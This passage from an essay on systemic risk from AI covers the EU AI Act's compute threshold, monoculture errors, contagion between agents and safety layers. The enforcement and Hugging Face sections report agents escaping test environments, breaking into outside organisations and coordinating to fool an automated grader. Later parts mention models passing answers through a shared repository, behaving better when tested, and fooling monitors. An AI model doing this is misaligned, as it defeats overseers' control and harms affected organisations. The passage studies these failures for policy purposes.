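where N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* also counts later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data.

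A company can therefore estimate before training whether its model will exceed the threshold. It can also contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not create a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Hacker and colleagues think this option is essential because, without it, a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards would count as a systemic risk based on its capabilities alone.

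The threshold increasingly covers models that the definition does not. The definition covers only the most advanced models, and that standard rises with each new release. The threshold stays at 10²⁵ until somebody changes it, so more models cross it as computing gets cheaper. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) reports that about 25 models had crossed it by 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI companies, was drafted on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic risk rules. Its lead drafters warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the figure when necessary, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still had the original number.

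| | Banks | Platforms | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | A score of at least 130 | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What regulators observe | Share of the system's activity | Size of the audience | Ability, or computation as a substitute |
| Main duty | Hold extra capital | Assess and reduce the listed risks | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
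| What the test can miss | Many similar smaller banks | Harm on smaller services | Weaker models in wide use |

### The four specified risks

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that follows it benefits from a presumption that it complies with the parts of the Act the Code covers. The Safety and Security Chapter specifies four systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** A model makes it much easier to carry out an attack, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
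- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence.** A model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation.** A model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must always assess these four risks and look for others. They analyse each risk and decide whether it is acceptable, using criteria they write themselves. If it is not, they add safeguards and assess it again. They usually also have to let independent experts test the model, and the Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most tests.

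All four specified risks can meet the three conditions of the working test, but none always does.

| Specified risk | A case that passes the test | A case that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | An engineered virus that spreads and overloads hospitals | A poison gas attack on one building |
| Loss of control | A model disrupts many services that rely on it | A model breaks into one company's computers |
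| Cyber offence | An attack on software that many power companies share | The theft of one company's files |
| Harmful manipulation | Voters lose the ability to hold an election they can trust | A fraudster persuades one official to make a payment |

Biological attacks fit the test best, because infection spreads from person to person. Most chemical attacks would resemble Bhopal, where the harm was mainly direct and local. A nuclear explosion would destroy a city directly, but it would be systemic mainly through its later effects, such as a wider war or a famine.

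Whether loss of control is systemic depends on how much else relies on the model and on how it does harm. Cyberattacks are systemic when the victims share software or need one another's services. Manipulation is the hardest to classify. An election has a clear function, and voters who all consult the same model are all exposed to it. But it is difficult to say how much distortion stops an election from working, and people have always tried to influence voters.

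The Code's list therefore mixes systemic risks with risks that are simply very large. The Code classes "compounding or cascading" effects as a contributing characteristic of systemic risk, not an essential one. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act likewise mentions a possible "chain reaction" as one danger among many. In finance research, a risk is usually considered systemic because of such effects.

The four risks also fit the third part of the legal definition poorly. Someone could use a chatbot to plan a biological attack even if no other product, such as hospital software or a recruitment tool, were built on the same model. The harm would spread from person to person rather than along a chain of products.

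### What "specific" means

Hacker and colleagues mainly criticize the Act for treating systemic risk as a property of a single model, when they think it is a property of interactions. They argue that weaker models can also cause widespread harm, as when image generators well below the frontier produce fake nude pictures. Whether the Act can cover such harm depends on how the word "specific" is interpreted, and they offer three readings.

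On the narrowest reading, a risk is systemic only if the most advanced models alone pose that kind of risk. Almost no risk would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.

Another possibility is that the level of risk must be much higher in the most advanced models. If an old model gives a would-be attacker a little help with a biological weapon and a new one gives a great deal, the new model's risk would count as specific. Even a serious risk would not count if it were equally high in both.

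On the broadest reading, the risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models have them too. The ability to write text would qualify, so large-scale false statements and discrimination could count as systemic risks. Hacker and colleagues prefer this reading but conclude that the second reading fits the law better. The Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computation, which would make little sense if the ability to write text were enough.

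False statements show the effect of that conclusion. In a 2024 study that asked models to find references for medical reviews, GPT-3.5 made up about 40 per cent of its references and the more advanced GPT-4 about 29 per cent. If newer models make fewer errors, the risk is not specific to them, even if far more people rely on their answers. A lawyer could argue that a better model's mistakes are more convincing and so do more harm, but Hacker and colleagues consider this a limited argument at best.

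They also describe a "moving target problem". When a better model appears, an older one may no longer match the most advanced models and so may stop posing a systemic risk in law, even though the same people could still be using it for the same purposes. The computing threshold reduces this problem, since a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations stays above it.

The Act can cover a less capable model only if the Commission designates it as having an equivalent "impact". One criterion is the number of users, and a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have high impact through its reach. But Article 3 still requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a company with a popular but mediocre model would have a good argument against designation.

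### The case for testing capability

One argument for the Act is that a single misuse of a capable model can cause wide harm. If a model helped one person release a contagious virus, the virus would spread through contact between people, which makes the risk systemic however few users the model has. Counting users would therefore be a poor safeguard. A model with 1,000 users could be as dangerous as one with 100 million if one of the 1,000 wanted to build a weapon. In the vocabulary of disaster research, the Act regulates a hazard and leaves the vulnerability, such as crowded hospitals, to other laws.

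Another argument is that a developer can test what a new model can do before it has any users or products built on it. A bank, by contrast, already has links that regulators can score. Early testing matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Its advantage is limited because a test can find only the abilities its designers thought to look for. According to Recital 111, people may also understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market.

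The threshold is also enforceable, because a company can count operations much more easily than anyone can measure a model's effect on public debate. Hacker and colleagues accept that a clear threshold can spare small companies and direct officials to the most likely sources of danger, but they object to putting it inside the definition. They would define systemic risk broadly and then state separately which companies have to meet the strictest duties.

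That would be clearer, and the law would no longer imply that weaker models can't be systemic. But it wouldn't reduce any risk by itself, because the strictest duties still wouldn't apply to weaker models unless legislators extended them. Other laws already fill part of the gap, as the investigation of Grok shows. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, however much computation went into training them.

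Which side is right depends on the kind of harm. A model's capability is a good guide to the danger that one person will misuse it, but not to what happens when thousands of organisations rely on an ordinary model. Silicon Valley Bank's size was a similarly poor guide to the danger it posed.

### Has the Act turned uncertainty into law?

Carey goes further and argues that legislators used "systemic risk" as a placeholder because nobody knows much about the large-scale harm that AI will do. The resulting legal category is flexible, but companies can learn little from it about which harms they must prevent. The definition is also circular, because capabilities count as "high-impact" when they match the most advanced capabilities so far.

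Carey compares this with EU fishing rules that set the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned the idea, because removing the largest fish leaves smaller ones to breed. A fixed rule based on uncertain science can be wrong for years, but companies have little to plan around if legislators leave the rule open.

This argument is persuasive about the definition but less so about the threshold. Carey says that neither high-impact capabilities nor the computing threshold gives companies certainty in advance, because both are based on past models. But a company can calculate how much computation it will use before training starts. The threshold's weakness is that it may pick out the wrong models. Some vagueness may also be useful, since firms can game precise criteria, as the IMF, BIS and FSB warned in 2009.

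Carey also objects that the law leaves much of the definition to the companies that create the risk. These companies took part in the discussions on the Code and carry out most of the assessments, so they may concentrate on harms that engineers can test for. The final Code gives this objection some support, because companies must consider discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights, but these are not among the four types of risk they must always assess. However, independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission can now check the companies' work.

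Finally, Carey distinguishes models from systems, which are finished products built on models. Developers of the most advanced models have many duties, but a company that builds a product on one has few beyond transparency, unless the product falls into a "high-risk" category such as medical devices. A model below the threshold could do serious damage if it helped to run a power grid. For now, the gap is wider than legislators intended because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

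### Enforcement up to December 2026

That postponement is part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. It moved most of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. It did not change the definition of systemic risk or the computing threshold. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the Omnibus also made the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of systems whose provider developed the underlying model. One authority can now examine both the model and the product, which partly answers Carey's objection.

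Developers of the most advanced models have had to meet the systemic risk rules since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical discussions with companies as the first choice and these powers as a fallback.

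The first big test concerns loss of control. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). On 9 October the Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on such incidents (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

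On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only requested information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act may not cover the two incidents, because both took place during testing and Article 3 excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Under Recital 110, systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life, which supports this view, and companies that signed the Code promised to manage risk during development too. But a recital only helps to interpret a law, and the Code is voluntary. If the models were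 not yet on the market, the wording of the exemption favours the companies. That would leave a serious gap in the law, because a model that can break out of a laboratory is already dangerous during development.

The break-ins were not systemic by the working test. They harmed four organisations, and no service the wider public depends on is reported to have failed. But the break-ins do show that a loss of control can begin before a model has any customers, when neither its reach nor its use in other products would have alerted a regulator.

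The AI Office also has few people for this work. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security Chapter had recommended 100.

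## How AI could cause systemic failure

The evidence that AI could cause a systemic failure comes from laboratory tests, mathematical models, one large incident involving AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and comparisons with ordinary software. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 academic papers and identifies 13 categories of risk, including loss of control and harm to animals, and 50 sources of those risks. It uses the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, so its categories cover large harms whether or not linked failures cause them. It also does not assess how plausible any of the risks are.

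Sorting the risks by how a failure would spread is more useful here. Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk: a single widely used model, several models that fail together, a model built into an online platform, and a model built into an institution such as a police force. Cecchetti and colleagues rank 11 features of AI that could worsen systemic risk in finance. The table combines the two lists.

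| Mechanism | Level | Main feature of AI, with its rank | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monoculture | One model, or several similar ones | Similar models (3rd) | Shared errors observed in tests; wider failure only argued |
| Spread between agents | Several models | Speed (5th) | Threshold modelled; one large incident observed |
| Lack of substitutes | One model | Few providers (2nd) | Observed in other software; mostly argued for AI |
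| Gradual dependence | Platforms and institutions | Too much trust in AI (4th) | Some loss of skill observed; loss of human influence only argued |

The difficulty of monitoring AI comes first in the ranking, which reflects the advisers' judgement. This difficulty makes all four mechanisms harder to notice in time.

### Monoculture

Suppose 1,000 clinics use AI to check prescriptions, and each clinic's model has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year. If the clinics use separate models that fail independently, about 10 will have a failure in a typical year, and almost never more than 20, so their patients can go to other clinics. If all the clinics share one model, all 1,000 will have a failure in one year out of 100 on average, and none will in the other years. The average is 10 clinics a year in both cases, but when the shared model fails, patients have no unaffected clinic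 to go to.

The 2026 paper *Monoculture Robust Learning* credits the formal version of this argument to Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. In 2021 they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each employer or lender and still leave society worse off, because everyone then makes the same mistakes.

Real models are neither independent nor identical. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did highly accurate models from different companies. As models improve,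 they may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

Tests also suggest that language models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running on the same model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Comparing models two at a time can understate the risk that many will fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covered 67 models and found that, on open-ended questions in maths, coding and science, all of them failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs implied.

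*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations are less alarming than they look, because any two sensible forecasters will both be wrong when something unlikely happens, even if they work independently. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a deeper doubt about measures of excess agreement between models. Suppose two students who have never met take a test on which half the questions are hard, and each answers every easy question correctly and every hard one wrongly. Both score 50 per cent, so someone who knew only their scores would expect them to be right or wrong together on half the questions, but they are on all of them. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty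 of each question, most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, including in data that Kim and colleagues had used.

However, this adjustment can also hide a real monoculture. Researchers have to estimate how hard a question is from the models' own results, so a blind spot that all the models share looks like a hard question. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess correlation when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, but it appeared once they added models from other companies. They conclude that they cannot yet tell which explanation is right.

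Why models make the same mistakes affects the remedy, because buying from several suppliers won't help if every model finds the same cases hard. It also matters whether the people AI replaces would have made more varied mistakes. A 2025 study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that models' answers on creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did. A similar comparison for medical or lending decisions would be more informative.

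Shared errors can harm people even when no service stops. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the quarter of applicants their model ranked highest. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, though some of them were presumably unsuited to the job. If the firms had instead picked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent would have got none. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg have argued that monoculture can help applicants on average, because firms still hire about the same number of people and those with several offers can choose among them, but applicants whom every model ranks low are worse off.

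### Is one good model safer?

A shared model might also fail less often, because its developer can spend more on testing and one repair can fix it for everyone. If the clinics' shared model fails once in 500 years instead of once in 100, the average number of clinic failures drops from 10 a year to two. Separate models would then be safer only if 1,000 simultaneous failures did more than five times as much harm as 1,000 separate ones. A difference that large is quite possible if the failures close pharmacies, but unlikely if they delay paperwork.

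The Colombian law test supports this reply. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so on about 14 per cent of questions a model gave the right answer but it did not win the vote.

It is hard to show that a shared model fails so rarely, which weakens the reply. 1,000 clinics that share a model provide little more evidence than one clinic would, because their failures are linked, like those of banks exposed to the same property crash.

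### How failures could spread between agents

A fault can also pass from one agent to another. For example, an attacker who controls one agent can make it write to a file that other agents read. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts the mathematics of epidemics to this problem.

Let c be the average number of agents to which each agent is connected, and q the chance that a fault crosses any one connection. The "branching ratio" is then

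β = cq

Like the reproduction number of a disease, it has a threshold of 1. Above that, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a share S of all the agents, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

For example, if each agent is connected to ten others and the fault has a 5 per cent chance of crossing each connection, β is 0.5 and the outbreak stays small. If the chance is 20 per cent, β is 2 and the outbreak can reach about 80 per cent of the agents.

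Dividing the agents into four isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one place to about 20 per cent of them, but it would not protect against an attacker who could start outbreaks in all four groups at once.

A compromised agent might also persuade another to take a harmful action by making the request look authorised. Nagaraj and Lee add this route to the technical one. If the technical branching ratio is 0.8 and the one for persuasion is 0.4, the total is 1.2, and an outbreak could reach about 31 per cent of the agents, although neither route could sustain one alone. This assumes that a persuaded agent can also spread the technical fault. If it can only persuade others, the outbreak dies out.

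All these numbers are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee chose theirs to show how the model behaves, and they call estimating real values the main unsolved problem. The model also connects agents at random, whereas real networks often have hubs. It shows that a threshold can exist, but not whether the agents at any bank or company are near it.

Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents could fail together without sharing a model, if they copy one another more when conditions are bad. The early evidence on copying is fairly reassuring. They describe an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which AI agents replaced finance professionals in a trading game. The agents followed their own information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for people. Agents told to maximise profit did begin to copy others when copying was profitable, though they often still didn't. Nagaraj and Lee's result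 assumes that agents copy more under stress, which no experiment has yet tested.

Other work on groups of agents mostly describes what could go wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures into three types: agents with the same goal fail to coordinate, agents with different goals fight, or agents cooperate when people need them to compete. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) constructs scenarios for an electricity grid and a welfare system. In one, agents that trade electricity all follow the same signals and make the market unstable. Such scenarios can help engineers decide what to test, but they are not evidence that a real grid would behave this way.

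### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence from real agents comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking ability, and each was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these later joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how an automated scorer would grade their work so that they could fool it.

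Spread between agents and common exposure both contributed to the incident. It resembled an outbreak in that agents joined over several days, often after reading what others had written, and together they did things that none could have done alone. But many had the same problem before they made contact, because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. They also ran on a small number of models, and some of the growth came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched during the test. The published figures are not enough to calculate a branching ratio.

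Most of the agents in the test never joined the discussion. OpenAI had also removed some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, so the incident does not show how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way. METR's account also has gaps. Its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, their data lacked some of the activity, and they had so much material that they relied heavily on analysis by AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

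There is clearer evidence that monitoring was slow. The agents began to communicate on 8 July and the attack was under way by 11 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the breach until about a week after it happened. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. An internal alert two days later led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. A week's delay could have caused serious harm if the target had been a hospital or a payment system.

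### Lack of substitutes

Microsoft estimated that the faulty CrowdStrike security update of 19 July 2024 crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 per cent of the total. The effects were disproportionately large because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion in total.

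An ordinary programming error caused the crashes. The program expected 21 pieces of information but received 20, and CrowdStrike's automatic checks failed to catch the mismatch. The computers crashed at the same time because of their common exposure to the update, and the lack of a substitute prolonged the disruption. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the crashed computers could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Customers could not switch to another security company either, because their machines would not start. Southwest Airlines was largely unaffected and kept flying.

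This is some evidence against the idea that a shared product is safer because its developer can fix it quickly, since the developer did so here and the damage still lasted for days. However, most companies use AI models over the internet, so a provider can often restore the old version for everyone at once. That makes a failure more like a power cut than like millions of broken machines. ChatGPT was partly unavailable for more than ten hours on 10 June 2025, which mostly caused inconvenience.

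Such an outage does more harm as more organisations rely on AI. Cecchetti and colleagues report that only 13 per cent of EU companies outside finance used it in 2024, up from 8 per cent a year earlier. An outage that was a nuisance in 2025 could do more damage once hospitals or power companies no longer have the staff and procedures that AI replaced.

Customers can arrange a backup provider, but it may not have enough capacity if they all need it at once. Suppose three companies each handle 30 million requests an hour and could each handle 36 million. If one fails, the other two have room for only 12 million of its 30 million requests. Hospitals had the same problem with backup suppliers of intravenous fluids in 2024. A customer's main and backup providers may also run their models in the same data centres, where one fault could stop both.

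Cecchetti and colleagues point out that a systemic failure in finance could start outside the financial system. If an AI system running an electricity grid or a telephone network failed, digital payments and trading could stop too. This is plausible, but so far it is supported only by argument.

### The outages of November 2026

Failures that happen around the same time may not share a cause, though they can easily seem to. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.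 Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

Whether five large outages in a week are surprising depends on how common such outages are. If 50 happen each year at random, a calendar week with five or more will occur in about one year out of seven. If only 20 happen each year, such a week will occur less than once every 300 years on average. Anyone who cites the cluster as evidence therefore needs to define a large outage first, because it is tempting to choose the definition after seeing the news.

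AI may still have played an indirect part. AI tools have found many flaws in software, and organisations are hurrying to repair them before attackers can use them. Hasty repairs sometimes break things, and the US director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the National Security Agency's outage. If many organisations are rushing changes for the same reason, they share a risk even though no AI system has failed. But one official's explanation of one outage is not enough to show that hasty repairs caused the others.

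### Gradual dependence

AI could also weaken important systems slowly, while each product works as its makers intended. Hacker and colleagues' example at the level of institutions is software that predicts where crimes will happen. If police spend more time in a district, they record more crimes there, and the software then sends them back. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this with drug arrests in Oakland, California. They estimated that the software would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although drug use was similar in both groups.

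Some direct evidence suggests that people lose skills when they rely on AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the doctors may have been busier or seen different patients in the later period. If the effect is real, an AI outage would leave patients worse off than if the clinics had never used AI.

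*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "systemic" mainly for much larger changes of this kind, such as mass unemployment, concentrated power and dependence on machines for thinking. These changes can happen without any single AI system misbehaving. There are two arguments for how they could end in catastrophe.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the first argument, that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some influence even where their formal rights are weak. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, any company or government that keeps relying on people risks losing to competitors that don't. People then lose wages and bargaining power, and institutions have less reason to consider their interests. These losses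 also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence the laws that might have protected workers. People might permanently lose the ability to change course, even if no AI system seizes control.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of Hacker's co-authors, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and rights violations each weaken society. None of them destroys society alone, but together they leave it unable to survive a shock that it could once have absorbed.

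Kasirzadeh's scenario fits the working test for systemic risk fairly easily, because it ends with linked failures in systems that people depend on. The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* is harder to classify, because factories and governments might run better than ever. It counts as a systemic failure only if part of the function of these institutions is to serve people and respond to them. Governments do seem to have that function, but this is a judgement about what institutions are for, like deciding whether a lending system's function includes lending fairly.

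Nobody has observed either process from start to finish, and both arguments face serious objections. Kasirzadeh's argument holds only if several kinds of damage build up faster than society can repair them. Societies do repair damage, for instance by patching software or passing new laws. Nobody has measured how close any country is to a breaking point, a problem that also limits other theories of slow stress and sudden collapse.

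The main objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people can have influence even if their work isn't needed. Pensioners no longer work, but they vote and own property, and governments pay close attention to them. If AI systems do what people ask, people could also use them to protect their own interests. A related objection is that the owners of AI would still have plenty of influence, so the real danger is that a few people gain power over the rest. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in societies that still depend on human workers and soldiers, and that votes and ownership give people influence only as far as institutions enforce them.

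Countries that depend on oil are a partial test of whether governments stay answerable to citizens they need less, because oil revenue leaves them needing relatively little from taxpayers. In 2001, Michael Ross found that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since even an oil state needs people to staff its army and police, and advanced AI might remove that need too. But it suggests that governments can stay answerable to citizens for reasons other than needing their work, and that institutions built before the money arrives can last.

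## Which lessons from the four fields apply to advanced AI

The comparison between AI and oil wealth is an argument from analogy, and so is the advice that AI companies should copy banks or nuclear plants. That advice has four premises:

1. A measure reduced a certain kind of failure in another field.
2. It worked there because certain conditions held.
3. Advanced AI can fail in the same way.
4. The same conditions hold for AI.

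So the measure should also reduce that failure in AI. This conclusion is only probable, because nobody can be sure they have listed every condition that mattered.

Surgical checklists, an idea from aviation, show how a practice borrowed from another field can disappoint. In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when eight hospitals introduced a checklist. Ontario then required its hospitals to report how often they used one. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues compared deaths at 101 Ontario hospitals before and after checklists were introduced, and found that the fall from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent was not statistically significant. The checklists were similar, but the first eight hospitals had trained their teams as part of a study, while some in Ontario may only have filled in a form.

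Finance has borrowed from nuclear engineering too. In *Computer trading and systemic risk* (2012), Robin Bloomfield, an expert on the safety of computer systems, and Anne Wetherilt of the Bank of England asked what regulators of computer trading could learn from the nuclear industry. Both fields depend on software and can fail faster than people can react. But traders, unlike machinery, change their behavior in response to a safeguard. Stock exchanges use "circuit breakers", which pause trading after a large fall to give people time to think. When China introduced them in January 2016, investors seem to have rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the authorities dropped the scheme within a week.

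Researchers disagree about how closely AI rules should follow existing rules in other fields. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three positions. Some would transfer existing controls with only minor changes. Others find that methods from aviation and medical devices reveal hazards in AI, but would add continuous monitoring after release. A third group would choose a different tool for each kind of harm. Kierans and colleagues take this third view, which fits the mixed record of past transfers.

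### How AI differs from the older fields

An AI model, unlike a pump, may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Some European banks did something similar when they shrank their business just before the date on which regulators measured it, so Nagaraj and Lee slightly overstate the difference when they think banking has nothing comparable. But people at those banks chose to do this, whereas a model might adapt to a test without its developer knowing.

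Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can copy the model in moments. A thief could run a copy where the developer can't switch it off. But copying also lets a developer put thousands of copies through different tests at once, which nobody can do with a bank or a reactor.

Models also change within months, whereas a reactor can run for 40 years on much the same design, so evidence about a model soon goes out of date. By the rule of three, 90 days without an incident show with 95 per cent confidence only that the daily chance of one is below about 3 per cent, and by then the developer may be preparing a replacement.

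Reactor engineers can calculate from physics how power will respond if the cooling water boils. AI has no settled theory of this kind. Developers can predict fairly well how much a model's average error will fall as the model gets larger, but nobody can work out from its weights what it will do in an unfamiliar situation.

Finally, AI systems face attackers, who, unlike floods, look for weaknesses. Banks and nuclear plants have enemies too, but Nagaraj and Lee expect attackers to cause most of the worst losses from AI agents. They calculate expected harm by multiplying the chance of a harmful action, the severity of the harm that nobody reverses, and how far it reaches. An attack can raise all three together, so multiplying their separate averages can understate the expected loss. Suppose that on nine days out of ten an agent has a 1 per cent chance of doing harm, its operators fail to reverse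 a fifth of the damage, and the harm reaches 10 accounts. On the tenth day, during an attack, the figures are 20 per cent, four-fifths and 100 accounts. Multiplying the three averages gives a loss of about 0.14 accounts a day, but the true average is 1.6, about 11 times as much.

### Supervise the whole system as well as each firm

Bank supervisors learned to look at the whole system because rules that make each bank safer can leave them all exposed to the same loss. AI has the same problem wherever many organisations rely on one model. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a company that secures its agents also protects everyone whose agents deal with them, but it isn't paid for that protection, so it spends too little on security. In their model, the shortfall grows with the number of others the company's failure could reach.

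This kind of supervision requires someone to know which organisations depend on which others. Banks tell regulators about their large debts to one another, but governments have no comparable list of the hospitals and power companies that rely on each AI model. In finance, EU law has required firms since January 2025 to keep a register of their technology suppliers, and in November 2025 regulators used the registers to designate 19 suppliers as critical. Governments could extend the registers to other essential services and ask hospitals to practise working for a day without their AI supplier.

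The AI Act does little of this because it focuses mainly on single models, which Hacker and colleagues criticize. The lesson from banking therefore applies, but hardly anyone has acted on it. A register would be useful even if nobody could calculate the total risk from it, because it would show which supplier's failure would affect the most services.

### Make safeguards fail independently

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three layers of protection: monitoring to detect bad behaviour, alignment training to make it less likely, and security to limit what a model can reach. As in a nuclear plant, extra layers help only if whatever defeats one does not also defeat the others.

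Suppose an agent escapes from its isolated test environment in 1 run out of 100, and a monitor misses 1 escape in 20. If these failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens once in 2,000 runs. But if the agent can also fool the monitor in a tenth of escapes, it happens about once in 690 runs.

Engineers can find and remove some shared weaknesses. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models used an internal software repository as a message board, exchanging answers between training samples that should have had no contact. The repository linked the samples much as pipes at Fukushima carried hydrogen from one reactor to another. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had removed some shared services from its research systems and designed its network so that a single break-in would not be enough to give a model unauthorised internet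 access.

Other shared weaknesses are harder to remove. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If a monitoring model and the model it monitors have had similar training, they may have the same blind spots. Using a monitor from another company would help a little, as would limits that don't depend on AI, such as physically disconnecting a machine from the network.

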